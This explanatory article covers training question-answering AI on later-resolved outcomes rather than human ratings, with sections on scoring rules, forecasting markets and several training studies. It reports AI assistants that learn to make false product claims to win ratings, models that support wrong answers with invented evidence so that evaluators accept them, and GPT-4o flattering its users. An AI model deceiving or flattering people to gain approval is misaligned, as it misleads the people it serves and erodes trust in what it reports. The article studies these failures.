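# Training question-answering AI on later-resolved outcomes instead of human judgments

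## What it means to train on outcomes rather than on human judgments

Outcome training rewards an AI system's answer to a question according to how the event in question turned out, regardless of what anyone thought of the answer at the time. For open-ended questions, most developers instead ask people which of several answers is better and adjust the system towards the answers people prefer. The system, called the answerer, can then learn to say what people will believe, which is usually but not always the truth. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets have scored people by outcomes for decades, using arithmetic that dates back to a 1950 paper on forecasting rain.

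For example, an AI might be asked in early May whether a closed bridge will reopen by 1 June. It has the county's announcement that the work will finish on 20 May and a contractor's notice that the steel bearings will arrive four weeks late. On this evidence, a fair estimate of the bridge's chance of reopening in time is perhaps 20%.

Suppose a person rates two answers today. One puts the chance that the bridge will open at 95% and cites the county, and the other puts it at 20% and mentions the bearings. The rater has read the announcement and sees people working at the site when she drives past every morning, so she is sure the bridge will open and picks the 95% answer. Training then makes answers of that kind more likely, so the answerer learns to trust announcements and leave out awkward notices. The rater made an honest effort but was wrong, and nobody comes back in June to correct her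 rating.

Now suppose the developers wait until 2 June, when someone checks whether the bridge has opened and finds it shut. Each answer gets a penalty equal to the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for open, 0 for shut). The penalty is 0.9025 for the 95% answer and 0.04 for the 20% answer. The answerer learns something about late bearings, and the rater's confidence does not affect the score.

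A single event can still mislead. If the crew had found spare bearings and opened the bridge on 30 May, the penalty would have been almost nothing for the 95% answer and 0.64 for the 20% answer, and training would have wrongly pushed the model toward the 95% answer. But if 20% is the right figure for questions like this, the average penalty over many of them is 0.72 for the confident answer and 0.16 for the cautious one, because the noise in outcomes averages out. Adding more raters would not remove the rater's error in the same way, because a hundred people who have read the same announcement will mostly make the same mistake.

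When raters are right, the two rewards agree, so an answerer that reports its best estimate and one that predicts what raters will say give the same answers. This makes the problem hard to spot. The answers differ only when raters are wrong, which experiments with a sales assistant show happens in practice, and on those questions the ratings count against the better estimate.

### How ratings become a reward

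Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, to train models on human ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to make its GPT-3 model follow instructions. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked several of its outputs to the same request. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, on these rankings to predict which output the contractors would prefer. In the last step, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. No person reads the answers in this step, and the reward is a prediction of what a contractor would have liked. The researchers acknowledge that the result reflects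 the "stated preferences of a specific group of people".

Lambert (2025) derives the usual formula for the reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score the reward model assigns and σ is a curve that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, and an answer's truth counts only so far as it influenced the person who chose. Lambert points out that the winning answer is often not correct, merely better than the alternatives shown, and that both may be wrong. He contrasts a request for a poem about a goldfish, where there is little but preference to go on, with a question about who is president. The bridge question has a definite answer, like the question about the president, but nobody knows it on the day of the rating, so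 in practice the rater goes by preference, as with the poem.

Human feedback can still make models more truthful. The models that Ouyang and colleagues trained with it gave truthful and informative answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark about twice as often as plain GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, they invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But a rater can check a summary against the supplied text, and she has no such text when she judges a forecast for 1 June.

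RLHF is also no longer the only training a language model receives after its first training on text. Lambert now counts it as one of several methods, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code. Outcome training is closely related to that method, except that the answer key does not exist yet when the model answers.

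### Scoring a probability

Rewarding forecasts only for being right doesn't work, because a "no" at 51% gets the same reward as a "no" at 99%. The answerer has to state a probability, and the formula used to score it matters a good deal. The obvious formula, a penalty equal to the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if she reports 1.0.

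A proper scoring rule takes that temptation away. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the definition in terms of a penalty S(P, Q), the penalty that a forecaster expects if she reports the probabilities P while believing Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that no other report can beat the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Two strictly proper rules cover nearly all practical cases with yes-or-no questions:

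- The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.
- The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not. Higher is better, though many statisticians, Waghmare and Ziegel among them, put a minus sign in front and treat it as a penalty.

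Here is what a forecaster who believes 0.7 can expect from four different reports (natural logarithms):

| Report | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, and the 0.25 for a report of 0.9 is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81. In general, a forecaster who believes b and reports p expects a Brier score of b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The first term is the uncertainty in the outcome, which no report can reduce. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p equals b.

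The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" by studying how a forecast would affect their score, which was often easier than studying the weather. His original formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and gives twice the score of today's version. Ten sample forecasts in the paper score 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

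That constant 30% would have been perfectly calibrated. Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events they put at 70% should occur. Brier's colleagues were less well calibrated. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when they had put the chance at 80% or more. But calibration alone is easy to achieve, as the constant forecast shows. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts are those near 0 or 1, and his score improves only when a forecaster moves toward those extremes and turns out to be right.

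The argument so far concerns incentives for people, who have beliefs and may choose to misreport them. Waghmare and Ziegel show that it also applies to training a machine, in a statistical sense. A model that minimises a strictly proper score on average, over enough cases, ends up outputting the actual probability of the outcome given the evidence. Language models already learn from such a rule, since the standard loss for predicting the next word is the log score with its sign reversed. But the event being predicted is which word somebody wrote, so the model becomes good at predicting what people write about bridges.

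*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier term to the reward in the later stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model gives an answer and its confidence q, and receives 1 point for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q. If an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model states that chance as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which is p². The best policy is therefore to give the likeliest answer and state its true chance of being correct. Using the log score instead would not work. An answer with an even chance of being correct, given with a confidence of 0.5, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of zero, which would receive exactly 0.

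In their main experiment, the team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of those paragraphs. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37. Adding the Brier term reduced the gap to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy, which was 62.1% with the term and 63.0% without it. On six other sets of questions, the gap shrank less, from 0.46 to 0.21. The experiment supports proper scoring as a training signal, but it does not test forecasting, because the researchers already had the answers.

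The arithmetic above assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome. In the table, the chance of a yes stays at 0.7 whichever row the forecaster picks. That is close to true for late bearings, but a newspaper's forecast of a bank run can help to cause one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states this assumption and then drops it.

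### Tournaments and markets

A forecasting tournament applies these rules to people. The organiser publishes a question with resolution criteria, written rules specifying which evidence, from which source and by which date, will settle it. Under the criteria for the bridge, the answer might be yes if the county's road page lists it as open to cars at any time up to the end of 1 June. Forecasters enter probabilities and may revise them as news comes in. After the date, a resolver applies the criteria and records the outcome, a step called resolution. The resolver can be a person, a vote, a sensor or another AI model. The organiser then computes each forecaster's scores and averages them over many questions.

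The psychologist Philip Tetlock had scored political experts in a similar way for years before helping to lead the Good Judgment Project, a team that entered a tournament run by the US intelligence services' research agency from 2011. Waghmare and Ziegel report that Good Judgment Open, a public site that followed from the project, uses the Brier score and that its rival Metaculus uses the log score. The choice of score matters because two proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently, however many questions they answer. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score about a fifth worse than one who gave it 10%, but a log score twice as bad.

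In a prediction market, people make or lose money on their forecasts instead of being graded on them. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the bridge reopens by 1 June and nothing otherwise. If the price is 60 cents, a trader who thinks the probability is 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the price is too high sell. The price settles roughly where the money on the two sides balances, which is why people read 60 cents as a probability of 60%. This is approximate because fees, caution and limited funds keep traders from acting fully on their beliefs. The University of Iowa has run small real-money markets on elections since 1988, and newspapers now quote prices from much larger markets as though they were probabilities.

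Outcome training uses the resolution that decides the contract's payout as its target, rather than the market price. Prices are plentiful and available immediately, but a price is a human belief, or a blend of many weighted by money. If every trader has read the county's announcement and none has seen the contractor's notice, the contract trades at 95 cents, and an answerer trained to match prices loses reward for saying 20%, just as it did with the rater. Traders with money at stake may well be better judges than she was, but their prices are still human judgments. The payout depends only on what happens, so on 2 June the contract is worth nothing, whatever anyone paid for it. In outcome training, the price can serve at most as a benchmark for how well the answerer does.

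The bridge question met four conditions that other questions may not. First, it could be resolved, unlike a question about what would have happened under a different contractor. Second, it resolved within a month, soon enough for the developers to use the result. A question about whether the new bearings will last fifty years would still be unresolved when the answerer was no longer in use. Third, the county's page was accurate. If it had listed the bridge as open when only buses could cross, or if a clerk had forgotten to update it, the answerer would have been trained on the incorrect record. Fourth, the forecast did not affect the outcome. If the county engineer had read the forecast of 20% and sent a truck for bearings from another supplier, the bridge might have opened on time, and the answerer would have lost reward even though its warning had helped.

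## A sales assistant rated before and after the customer sees the result

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot in two ways, using simulated purchases. The early-rated assistant learned from ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation, and the late-rated assistant learned from ratings they gave after finding out what they had bought. The early-rated assistant learned to promise features that the products did not have.

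### The shop

Each conversation concerns three products of one kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. Every product has a price and eight features, and the shop's records list each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The assistant, which is the answerer here, can see these records. The customer sees at most the prices, so she has to ask the assistant. She must have one feature, such as 8K resolution, and in many versions she also wants the cheapest product that has it.

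In one test conversation, television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Television B cost $1,010, but the records did not list its resolution. The early-rated assistant told the customer that B had 8K and was the cheapest choice, so she bought it. The late-rated assistant recommended C.

The researchers scored how much the customer really benefited. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that fails her requirement scores −1. If the product meets her requirement, her score is the price of the cheapest product that meets it, divided by the price she paid. Buying C would score 1, and buying A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

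Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, played the customer during training, and no people took part. It talked to the assistants of two stores, decided what to buy, and then judged which store gave better service. It based the early ratings on the conversations alone. For the late ratings, it first simulated the outcome of the purchase, which was whether the product had the required feature. In the main version, which the researchers call partial hindsight, the customer found out only about the product it had bought. In another version, it received the full information.

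The team collected 10,000 of these comparisons to fine-tune two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tried both the usual RLHF procedure, which uses a reward model and an algorithm called PPO, and DPO, a shortcut that skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones.

### Why the early rating rewards a false promise

Suppose one store's assistant truthfully says that its cheapest 8K television costs $1,438, and another's falsely says that it has one for $1,010. The customer can't check either claim, so she believes both and prefers the second store, which seems to save her $428. Training on her preference makes answers like the second assistant's more likely. If she instead rates the stores after the television has arrived and turned out not to be 8K, she prefers the first.

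Liang and colleagues describe the early rating as the benefit the customer expects, given what she believes about the products. Her beliefs come largely from the assistant, so it can raise this rating either by finding her a better product or by making her think it has. The late rating depends on what the product is actually like, so a false description no longer helps once she has discovered that it is false.

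They also prove a bound on how much a rater can miss by looking back too soon. Suppose the benefits of a choice arrive step by step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the later steps can change her comparison of two answers by at most γ^(N+1) × (R − r)/(1 − γ), where R and r are the largest and smallest benefits possible in one step. With γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, the bound is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. Waiting longer therefore helps only with consequences that the rater eventually sees.

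Some customers never discover that the assistant misled them. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks and could not see the prices. Dishwasher A, at $950, and dishwasher B, at $770, both had them. The assistant rated after customers saw the result told her that only A did. She bought A and got her adjustable racks, but the simulated outcome gave her no way to learn that she had paid $180 too much. The researchers present this as a failure of partial hindsight.

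### What the two assistants did

With Llama-2-7B and PPO, the early-rated assistant received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average real benefit to its simulated customers was −0.71. Only a purchase that fails the customer's requirement scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have made such a purchase. The late-rated assistant had an average rating of 0.41 and an average benefit of 0.18. DPO gave similar results, with an average benefit of −0.51 after early ratings and 0.18 after late ones. The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

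The best count of false claims comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team. It tested the early-rated Llama-3-8B assistant with different records for the cheapest product. When the records did not specify whether the product had the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the records listed the feature as absent, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model believed. They concluded that training had weakened the connection between the facts and what the model told customers more than it had confused the model about the facts. For the late-rated assistant, *RLHS* reports truthful example conversations and better scores on general tests of truthfulness, but no rate of false claims.

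Liang and colleagues tested both assistants with 200 people recruited online. Half used the early-rated assistant and half used the late-rated one (both Llama-3-8B trained with DPO). Each participant was given one of ten shopping scenarios and could ask about the required feature and the price. The models had generated the answers in advance. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Afterward, buyers found out whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

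| Average result | Early-rated assistant | Late-rated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (from returns) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer either assistant. The early-rated assistant's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the benefit.

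The study shows that people believe the false promises and change their minds when they learn the truth. It is weaker evidence about how customers behave with their own money, since participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and the result they saw was a message about a product they would never own. It also doesn't test training on people's ratings. The researchers compared their simulated customer with people in only ten scenarios, and its preferred store matched the majority's in all of them.

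### Earlier and later evidence

Before the shopping experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had used tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

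For the reading task, the team tried one reward model built from judgments of similar arguments and another built from general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the team rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, to imitate how people checked code.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
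| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The trained reading model backed its wrong answers with invented evidence that the evaluators found more convincing, and some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

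Much of this effect may come from a faulty set-up. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that it cut the passages so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward models did not see the passage, so they could reward only how an argument sounded. The researchers fixed both faults in the general-reward version, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they put the faults back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

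Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic supervision, since people with little time cannot check long texts either. That fairly describes many raters, but it does not explain why the model should be unable to read the passage. Chandna and his co-authors did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more of the wrong answers still stands. But the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers is now much weaker. This objection applies less to the shopping experiment, because its assistant always had the records and could have answered truthfully. Its simulated customers lacked the records, as real customers do.

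Some evidence also comes from a product in use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and several other changes may have combined to cause the flattery, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which is close to what Liang and colleagues recommend.

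*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that risked distorting a user's view of reality or values, or leading the user to act against those values. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says severe cases occurred in between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations. The Decoder reports that users gave the risky conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, but that approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on distorted values or on advice that did not fit their values. Some wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. These figures compare different conversations, so they cannot show how any one user's opinion changed. But they fit the pattern in the shop, where hindsight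 corrected the ratings only when the customer found out that something was wrong.

### How far this is outcome training

The late rating depends on how the purchase turned out, as outcome training requires, but it is still the customer's judgment. The researchers could have left the customer out of the shop experiment, since they already had a formula that scored each purchase from the records. When the records settle a question of fact, such as whether television C has 8K, asking the customer afterwards can only introduce errors. Training without human ratings is also possible for questions about public events, once news reports show what happened.

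Ratings given after the outcome is known are also a poor way to score probabilities. Suppose the rater of the bridge forecasts returns on 2 June and marks each forecast down in proportion to its distance from what happened. That penalty is not a proper scoring rule, so an answerer trained on her late ratings would learn to exaggerate its confidence, even though she knew what had happened and rated sincerely. The problem doesn't arise in the shop, because whether a television has 8K is not a matter of chance.

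Simulating the outcomes makes the experiment less like training on real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcomes do little harm, because the assistant's words to the customer do not influence those outcomes. In one test, they ran the simulation with the small Llama-2-7B model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one. The benefit to customers fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from early ratings. Their argument is a good answer to the worry that the assistant could improve the simulated outcome through what it tells the customer, but it does not cover an assistant that learns to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator always simulated cheap dishwashers as reliable, recommending them would bring a high reward however often they broke down. Correcting that mistake would take real outcomes, because more simulated ones would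 repeat it.

The case for the late rating is stronger when the question is whether the advice benefited the customer. Whether a television was a good buy depends on the person watching it, and the experiment's formula is only the researchers' stand-in for her view. It gives −1 to any set without 8K, however cheap. A customer who finds she can't see the difference from her sofa may be delighted to have saved $428, and it would be odd to tell her she is wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people value the same outcome differently, and they suggest fitting the simulation to each user. On this view, the customer's opinion after a month with the television is the right evidence about whether the advice helped her, and ignoring it would only substitute the formula writer's opinion for hers.

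That case depends on her having the relevant facts. The dishwasher customer could not judge whether she had got a good deal, and neither could the Claude users who still held the false beliefs. An assistant rewarded for later satisfaction gains from keeping such people satisfied, just as an answerer can learn to imitate its evaluator's conclusions instead of reporting the facts. The remedy in the shop would be to check the factual claims against the records, show the customer the features and prices of all three products, and only then ask whether she is glad she bought the one she chose.

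## Language models trained on news events once they resolve

Later news reports can show whether an answer about a public event was right. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about the news and rewarded it according to what happened, without anyone rating its answers. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, better than that of a model seven times its size.

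### The training loop

The events were already over when training began, so the researchers hid the outcomes from the model instead of waiting for them. Each training question went through six steps:

1. The researchers picked a past date as the information cutoff and froze a collection of English-language news articles at that date, leaving out any article without a clear publication date.
2. An automated pipeline used only those articles to write a yes-or-no question about an event due within days or weeks.
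3. A separate language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read reports from after the cutoff and recorded whether the event had happened. This resolver never saw the forecasts, and training did not change it. The researchers discarded questions that it could not settle with high confidence.
4. The answerer, an open model called Qwen3-32B, received the question and the older news, wrote out its reasoning and ended with a probability. It made four separate attempts.
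5. Each attempt earned the log score of its probability.
6. An algorithm compared the four scores and made the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives a full example from a later round of the same procedure. As of 3 December 2025, the model had to estimate the chance that Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. It received summaries of ten news articles from the preceding two weeks. Some quoted American officials who claimed only minor details remained, while others reported that Russia had ruled out major concessions. The resolution criteria required a written agreement signed by both governments, so a unilateral pause in the fighting would not count.

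Articles can reveal an outcome despite the cutoff, and the resolver can get an outcome wrong. Turtel and colleagues consider the resolver's errors harmless noise because the resolver has no access to the model's predictions.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day on future events, stores the model's forecasts and updates the model once the events resolve. The outcomes cannot leak because they do not exist when the model makes its forecasts, but the speed of training is limited by how quickly events resolve.

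### One update, worked through

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the bridge question, answering 90%, 60%, 20% and 5%, and that 20% is a fair estimate of the chance that the bridge reopens in time. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from that attempt's score. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

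| Stated chance of opening | Log score if shut | Advantage if shut | Advantage if open | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −2.30 | −1.43 | +1.20 | −0.90 |
| 60% | −0.92 | −0.04 | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| 20% | −0.22 | +0.65 | −0.30 | +0.46 |
| 5% | −0.05 | +0.82 | −1.69 | +0.32 |

On 2 June the bridge is still shut, and the average of the four scores is −0.87. The 5% attempt is therefore reinforced most, although 20% was the better estimate. The last column gives the average advantage over many such bridges, one in five of which opens on time, and the 20% attempt has the highest. Turtel and colleagues combined 32 events in each update, so some of this averaging happened within each one.

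Comparing attempts at the same question also reduces the effect of luck. If a surprising event worsens all four scores, subtracting their average leaves only the differences between them, so the algorithm doesn't treat every attempt as a failure. But the method doesn't distinguish good reasoning from bad. An attempt that never mentioned the bearings and gave 5% because "bridges are always late" would get the same adjustment as one that gave 5% based on the contractor's notice.

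### What the training achieved

The training questions had cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025, and the test questions all had cutoffs in February 2025 or later. Turtel and colleagues used one test set of 500 held-out questions from their own pipeline and another of 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. They measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bands and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each band.

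| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, the larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

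Before this training, Qwen3-32B had a log score of −0.72 on both sets of questions, slightly worse than the −0.69 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

A constant forecast lower than 50% would be a harder test, because most events in such questions never happen. The researchers did not make this comparison or report how many of their test questions resolved yes. In the data for their later study, which they built the same way, 28.5% of questions resolved yes. A constant forecast of 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204 and a log score of −0.598 on that data. On the 500 generated questions in *Future-as-Label*, the trained model scored 0.198 and −0.598. If a similar share of those questions resolved yes, the model was hardly better than the constant forecast, and most of its improvement could have come from learning that the answer is usually no.

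The later study removes part of this doubt. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. Its Brier score fell from 0.186 to about 0.165, well below the 0.204 from a constant forecast. But a statistical breakdown attributed the largest part of the gain to removing a systematic bias, and the trained model gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. It improved less at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. Given one of each, the untrained model gave the event that happened a higher probability about 72% of the time, and the trained versions did so about 74% of the time.

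### Tests by other groups

Turtel and his three co-authors on *Future-as-Label* work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells tools for generating this kind of training data. Lightning Rod advertises that its software produced about 5,000 training examples on supply-chain disruptions in a few hours. The researchers have published their data and the trained model, but nobody outside the company appears to have rerun the experiment.

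Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 generated questions, after its research software had collected evidence for each. Mantic scored the model on a scale where always answering 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. On a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and tools, training added only about 3 points.

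Mantic did include a constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of comparable questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament. It would have scored 22.3, so both versions of the model did much better than the base rate. Another weakness of the test is that the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so the model learned from some events that took place during or after the test tournament. Even if no question appeared in both sets, training on events from late 2025 could help the model answer a question about that spring.

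In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket to train a small model to search for its own evidence. They report that calibration improved by 30–40% and that the model beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. On 265 questions, that difference is too small to show which model is better. If these are ordinary yes-or-no scores, both models did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25, perhaps because the questions were hard.

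### How training can distort a proper score

A year before *Future-as-Label*, the Lightning Rod group had run into a more basic problem with extreme forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added about 100,000 generated ones. The reward was a proper score, the Brier score with its sign reversed. Yet with the standard version of GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. On the question of whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's output described this as extremely unlikely and gave a probability of 0.000.

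The cause was an extra step in standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This makes the updates from every question about the same size, but the differences in size matter for forecasts. Suppose all the attempts at the bridge question are close to 20%, which is correct. Under the Brier score, an outcome of "shut" pushes the forecast down a little, and an outcome of "open" pushes it up four times as hard. Since "shut" is four times as common, the pushes cancel and the forecast stays at 20%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the pushes equally strong, so the four pushes down outweigh each push up and the forecast falls towards zero.

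*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derived the general rule, extending earlier work on yes-or-no questions. With large groups of attempts, the rescaled update moves the forecasts toward probabilities proportional to q(k)/σ(k), where q(k) is the true chance of outcome k and σ(k) is the spread of the attempts' scores if k happens. For the bridge, the spread is four times as large for "open", so "open" gets a weight of 0.2/4 = 0.05 and the other outcome gets 0.8/1 = 0.8. The target for "open" is therefore about 6% instead of 20%. Once the forecasts have fallen to 6%, the spreads differ even more, which lowers the target further.

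Ye and colleagues confirmed the effect by training the model with and without the division. With the division, the Brier score and the log score both got steadily worse, whichever one was used as the reward. Accuracy was about the same in both versions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the worse scores.

Removing the division cut the 2025 model's share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some answers now switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or became gibberish. The reward depended only on the final number, so it did not favour readable reasoning. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations, which reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

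The best version of that model, which took the median of seven answers, had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market price at the time of each forecast. A simulation that used the model's forecasts to bet against those prices still made a profit, gaining $52 on an outlay of $433 by buying one contract on every question. A profit was possible because a bet depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls, while the Brier score also depends on how far off the forecast is. If the price is 50%, the true chance 55% and the forecast 70%, the market has the better expected score, but buying at 50 cents still earns an average of 5 cents before fees. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. The researchers added one cent to each price for costs and assumed that the trades would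 go through, which is optimistic for markets with few traders.

### Why the choice of proper score still matters

Every strictly proper score gives the best average result for reporting the true probability, but a model never gets enough training to do that every time, and different scores penalise the same errors differently. Take a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 5%, and another who says 36% when it is 50%. Compared with reporting the true chance, both lose about 0.04 on average under the log score. Under the Brier score, the first loses 0.0016 and the second 0.0196, about twelve times as much. Training with the log score therefore puts more weight on getting small probabilities right, relative to those in the middle of the scale, than training with the Brier score does.

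The size of rare penalties also matters when each update uses only a few attempts. If the model gives an event a 0.1% probability and it happens, the log score penalty is 6.9, while the Brier penalty can never exceed 1. Mantic found training with the Brier score more stable and suggested this limit as the reason.

In the August 2026 study of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues, now including Philip Tetlock, trained GPT-OSS-120B with five proper scores and kept the questions, the number of steps and the other settings the same. All five versions beat the untrained model. The weakest was trained with Beta(8,8), a score that concentrates its penalties around 50%. That version's calibration error was 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the version trained with the log score and 0.110 for the untrained model. Most of the questions concerned unlikely events, so a score that barely separates a forecast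 of 5% from one of 15% probably gave the model little to learn from.

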